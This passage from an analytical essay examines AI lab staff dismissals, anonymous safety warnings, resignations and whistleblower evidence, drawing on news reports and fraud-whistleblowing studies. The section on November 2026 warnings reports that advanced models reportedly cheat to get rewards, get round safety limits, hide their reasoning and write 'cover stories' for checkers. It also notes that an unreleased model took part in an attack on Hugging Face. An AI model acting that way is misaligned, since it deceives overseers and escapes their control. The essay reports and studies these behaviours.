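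OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. A rival that learned the design of Astra could save months of work. If investigators asked for messages and found that staff had set them to disappear, they might reasonably have suspected a leak. But Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, and anyone who fears hackers has an innocent reason to use them.

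The public record doesn't establish that any of the three leaked anything, or that OpenAI punished them for their views. The company may know of a serious breach that it can't describe for legal reasons, or it may have sincerely suspected the wrong people. It may also have used a minor breach to remove employees it found troublesome, as Aschenbrenner believes it did to him. That last possibility would be easier to judge if OpenAI disclosed how it treated other staff who used Signal with outsiders. thezvi suggests the company may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case to explain less, since he could repeat what it had told him and make it look worse. Korbak says he got nothing in writing.

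Whatever OpenAI's motive, staff could see what had happened to colleagues who worked closely with outsiders. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but vague accusations would plausibly have that effect. If the company had published the rule the three broke, others could at least have avoided breaking it.

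The researchers' other fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to exclude outsiders, had not come true by late October. OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share. OpenAI had already promised embedded evaluators in September, so the letter at most made it harder for the company to back out.

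Anthropic's agreement with METR came closer to the clear rules that the three had asked for. The company told its employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures, so employees know what they may share. But a model's architecture can determine how much of its reasoning people can read, so the exception covers some of the information that Balesni thought mattered most.

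Jacob Coxon called METR's report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned from Anthropic soon afterwards. His resignation, the most widely read of the year, drew partly on the work Korbak had done on the inquiry while employed at another lab, an effect Korbak can't have planned.

### The warnings of November 2026

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon under their own names in September, but the warnings in November were anonymous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

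The sources said that models trained by trial and error get better at cheating to get their rewards as they become more capable, including by getting round safety limits. They also said that the most advanced models were showing less of their reasoning, and sometimes wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. Korbak and Balesni had warned about this kind of loss.

Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third group favoured keeping the best models for internal use. Several also said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and feared that they would choose profit over safety.

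An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at its own expense. The first point is a good argument against the third proposal, but not against stopping training, as some employees want. An unreleased model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a lab that kept its best models to itself could still use them to build stronger ones.

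OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had published them on 18 November, six days before Mills's article, so the article did not cause them. Infobae reported that they require, among other things, stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended while it is still in training. Employees' complaints inside the company could well have contributed, but OpenAI linked the requirements to its experience with models it had held back. Neither company had said that it would stop releasing models.

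The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the article as the view of one or two unhappy people. But readers can't tell how many of them worked at each company, how senior they were or which tests they had seen, and some were outsiders familiar with the debate. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Casar's demand that Americans hear from the employees directly. Sworn testimony would let legislators ask about particular models, as they did when William Saunders described OpenAI's security in 2024. But witnesses would have to identify themselves less than two months after OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

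### Successes that outsiders never hear about

When a former employee campaigns for a change, the public usually knows what she asked for and can see whether the lab agreed. A current employee who persuades her manager to run another test before a launch may leave no public trace. Her confidentiality agreement stops her from describing it, and taking credit would annoy the people she persuaded.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of staff influence from inside. Employees designed the safety tests that the model failed and reported the results to executives who had been planning a launch. The decision to shelve it matters more than almost any concession that former employees have won. But the public doesn't know whether the executives accepted the results immediately or staff had to fight for the delay.

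Disputes that staff lose are more likely to become public, because people who lose an argument have more reason to resign or talk to a reporter. Suppose staff at a lab raise 100 safety concerns in a year and management acts on 40 of them. If outsiders hear about 5 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, they will learn of 2 successes and 12 failures and conclude that staff get their way one time in seven. The true rate is two in five.

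Secrecy can also make persuasion from inside look more effective than it is. A lab has more reason to publicise the launches it delayed than the warnings it ignored, and employees who gave up after the first refusal may never tell anyone. When staff say they achieve a great deal in private, nobody can check the claim, and it gives them a justification for keeping their jobs.

Embedded evaluators could eventually provide better evidence, because they can see which concerns staff raised and what managers did about them. How useful that evidence is to outsiders will depend largely on what the labs let them publish.

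## What a departure costs

If staff win changes that outsiders never hear about, then when one of them leaves, the lab may lose more than outsiders can see. Nobody has measured that loss directly. The nearest evidence is a 2024 headcount by a former employee, a few surveys and interviews, and research on people who reported fraud in other industries.

### Safety work left undone

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated OpenAI's AGI safety staff had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Goldman named ten who had left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Jeffrey Wu, Todor Markov and the co-founder John Schulman. Ordinary turnover would hardly explain a loss of 14 people, since at 20 percent annual turnover a group of 30 should lose about four in eight months.

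But Kokotajlo counted only departures. OpenAI gave Goldman no figure, and there is no public count of the safety researchers it hired that year. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board that month. As a director, Kolter can ask hard questions about a launch, but he doesn't run the experiments that 14 researchers would have run.

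The company later broke up more safety teams, for a total of at least three in a little over two years, including the Superalignment team. In October 2024 it split up the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, as Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led that work, left. In August 2026 it disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed its models' risks and developed ways to reduce them, according to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*. OpenAI said other teams had taken over the work.

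A team's work does not always stop because people leave. Rosie Campbell, for example, left OpenAI after it had disbanded her team. Leike's team was already struggling to get computing power while he still led it, so some of its work would have gone undone even if everyone had stayed. A company that wants products sooner may both deprive a safety team of resources and drive its members away. The resignations and the lost work would then have the same cause, and persuading people to stay would not have saved much of the work.

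The time a lab spends on testing would be a better measure than the number of people it employs. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, lists a case from April 2025 in which anonymous insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. If they are right, important work went undone. But this doesn't show that departures were to blame, because a company in a hurry can shorten its tests however many testers it has.

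Researchers who leave also tend to keep working. Leike, Schulman and Markov all went to Anthropic, so the field kept the labour that OpenAI lost. OpenAI could still use their published work, but it would need someone inside to adapt their methods to its models, and Rohin Shah considers adapting methods the scarcer skill.

How much one departure disrupts a lab's safety work depends heavily on how many people are left to do it. According to AIWI's anonymous cases, xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. Losing one of them would remove at least a third of the team, while a lab with 100 safety researchers could probably redistribute one person's work within weeks. Specialists are an exception, since even a large team may have only one person who understands a particular test.

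### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave Goldman his estimate. He still had friends working on AGI safety there, and some of what he knew about the later exits presumably came from them. A former employee without such friends knows only what the lab was like when she left.

Knowledge about models goes out of date fastest. Judging by the number of launches David Robinson worked on, someone who left OpenAI would miss three or four within a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the models would by then handle tasks eight times as long as when she left. Her opinion of how dangerous they are might still be sensible, but it would no longer be based on inside knowledge.

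Knowledge of security weaknesses can also go out of date, because the company may fix them. William Saunders told senators in September 2024 what he had seen at OpenAI, but he had left early that year and couldn't inspect the systems again.

Former employees can remain good witnesses for years to what a lab's managers said and promised, though their knowledge of its current models may be out of date within a few months. Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024, but her 2026 testimony about a conversation with Sam Altman was still useful because the question was whether he had told her the truth at the time. The former employees' accounts of how OpenAI had recruited them were also still useful, for the same reason.

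Whistleblowers in other industries usually have more time before their evidence goes out of date. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists. In 80 percent of them the wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event, and where its end date was known it had typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it, so their evidence still described what the organisation was doing. An AI researcher who waits a year may be describing a model that the lab has already replaced.

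Friends inside the lab can keep a former employee's knowledge up to date, but talking to her has become riskier for them. In one of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team had connected a version of ChatGPT to the company's internal messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories with these records to identify which employees had had access to leaked information. After OpenAI's dismissals that October, a cautious employee might avoid discussing even harmless changes with a former colleague.

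Staff who stay and object can lose access to inside information too, if product teams stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, as Joshua Achiam feared. An objector who has lost her managers' trust could keep her job but learn about a launch only when the rest of the company does.

### Trust among the people who remain

A resignation could frighten the colleagues left behind or encourage them to speak up. To find out which, researchers would need to survey the same lab's staff before and after someone left, and apparently no one has published such a survey. In existing surveys and interviews, researchers have asked the simpler question of whether AI staff feel able to raise concerns at all.

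*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

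These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier labs. The 82 percent figure can't be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing how many people the agency surveyed, how it found them and how many declined to answer.

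Response rates could greatly change a survey's result. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and 20 percent of them distrust its reporting system. If 10 percent of the distrustful employees answer a survey but only 2 percent of the others do, 100 of the 180 replies will come from people who distrust the system. The survey would show 56 percent distrust, nearly three times the true figure. A survey could also understate distrust if the most frightened employees don't answer.

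AIWI invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. To exclude outsiders, AIWI planned to use controlled recruitment routes, check the answers for suspicious patterns and ask about small details that only lab staff would know.

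Anonymity makes those checks difficult. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, so AIWI may not know which lab a complaint concerns. AIWI also promises not to collect metadata, yet says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but someone who fears her employer would want to know what AIWI records. No results were public by early December 2026.

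For now, interviews are the most direct evidence from the labs. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This fear is plausible and hard for any law to address, because an employee can prove that she lost her job much more easily than she can prove that people stopped asking for her opinion. Interviews like these show that such distrust exists but can't establish how common it is. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* likewise argues that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on risks they understand, and its researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

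Jacob Coxon's resignation offers a rare view of how colleagues react to a departure. The Irish Times' *How talk in AI companies is increasingly turning to doomsday* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee told others that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Six of the dozen said some staff were now urging top executives to pause development. His departure seems to have made some colleagues more candid, at least in the first week, though people who talk to a reporter are probably bolder than most.

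Some employees talked on office messaging channels, but others preferred encrypted chats and private dinners. A lab gains little if its employees are candid only with one another. Their boldness also may not have lasted, since Tomek Korbak said after his dismissal in October that former colleagues at OpenAI were afraid to raise concerns.

### What happened to people who reported fraud

Economists have much better data on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that involved foreign or smaller companies, had been dismissed, or looked frivolous, which left 216. For each case they searched about 800 news articles to find who first exposed the alleged fraud.

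In the corporate fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed the fraud 17 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. They think access explains much of this difference, because staff come across evidence in their normal work while outsiders have to search for it. An employee who resigns loses that access.

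Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said that their company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous.

The 82 percent figure describes at most about 20 people, judging by the other percentages, and relies on their own allegations. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that a company stopped early, so it would never include an employee who warned her manager, was thanked and saw the problem fixed. But people who expected the worst retaliation may have said nothing, and speaking up could have harmed them more than it harmed the people in the sample.

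Beri and Baker found a similar pattern in their 30 cases. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent suffered harm to their careers. These figures are ranges because some cases lacked information. For example, 17 people clearly faced retaliation and three more might have. Four received death threats. But the lists they sampled contain only famous people whose reports succeeded, and retaliation may have helped make some of them famous.

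Money appears to have encouraged reporting more than legal protection did. In health care, where American law often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed after the Enron scandal had any effect. Most of the new AI laws offer protection without a reward, so they may encourage less reporting than their supporters hope.

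In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied what companies gain when staff report problems internally. They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which provides reporting systems, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

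Stubben and Welch had summarised an earlier version, covering more than 900 firms, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Firms that used their internal whistleblowing systems one standard deviation more than others had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over the next three years. They did not have more complaints to regulators, which would be expected if the reports simply reflected worse behaviour. Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019) adds that firms with healthy systems also received fewer and lower fines.

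However, the firms that used their internal reporting systems most were also more profitable, and firms with weak governance were less likely to use theirs actively. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves would have prevented fewer lawsuits than the findings imply. Still, the findings suggest that a lab shouldn't be reassured if internal reports fall after its most worried employees resign, because managers may be hearing about fewer of the lab's problems.

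Above all, fraud is illegal and people can check for it. If an accountant says her company recorded sales it never made, an auditor can look for the customers. Coxon's claim that the labs are gambling with people's lives can't be checked that way, and building a risky model may be legal. A court is therefore unlikely to prove him right or impose a fine that he could claim a share of. Lawsuits are also a poor way to judge whether internal warnings about AI were useful, because a lab could ignore a warning about losing control of its models and see no increase in lawsuits until the disaster happened.

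A former employee with a narrow complaint has more in common with a fraud whistleblower than with someone who objects to the whole AI race. If a tester says her lab skipped an evaluation it had promised to run, for example, an investigator can look for the results, and skipping it may break the law.

### What the objector pays

Most studies of whistleblowers measure the consequences of reporting an employer, often while still working there. They cover less about people who resign first and speak afterwards. Coxon had already quit Anthropic, so he could not be fired for his thread, and the 82 percent figure fits him poorly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him because of his memo, and the researchers it dismissed in 2026 are closer to the whistleblowers in those studies.

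Staying and objecting puts an employee's income at risk, but resigning makes a financial loss certain. An OpenAI employee on the package that Business Insider described, worth $800,000 a year including equity, would give up $600,000 a year by resigning if her next job paid $200,000. If she stayed and objected, and the chance of immediate dismissal were one in five, her expected loss in the first year would be $120,000, and she would have a four in five chance of keeping her access.

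This calculation leaves out the harm done by the accusation that often comes with a dismissal. OpenAI did not describe the breach of trust it alleged, so the three researchers can't easily answer the charge in front of future employers. Someone who resigns can explain her reasons first and choose the date, perhaps waiting until more of her shares have vested.

AI researchers may find new work more easily than most whistleblowers, since several labs compete for them. That helps someone who thinks one company is careless, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks every lab is reckless, because she would have to turn down most of the employers who want her skills.

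Results vary widely across AIWI's six named cases, which include people from other technology companies. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity that OpenAI later promised not to cancel. Three of the six founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he remains unemployed. AIWI says some change followed at the company in all six cases, but it chose them from a review of more than 70, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens.

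Shane Jones kept his job at Microsoft after complaining to regulators and the Senate about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator. Microsoft updated some of the product's safety features but never took it off the market.
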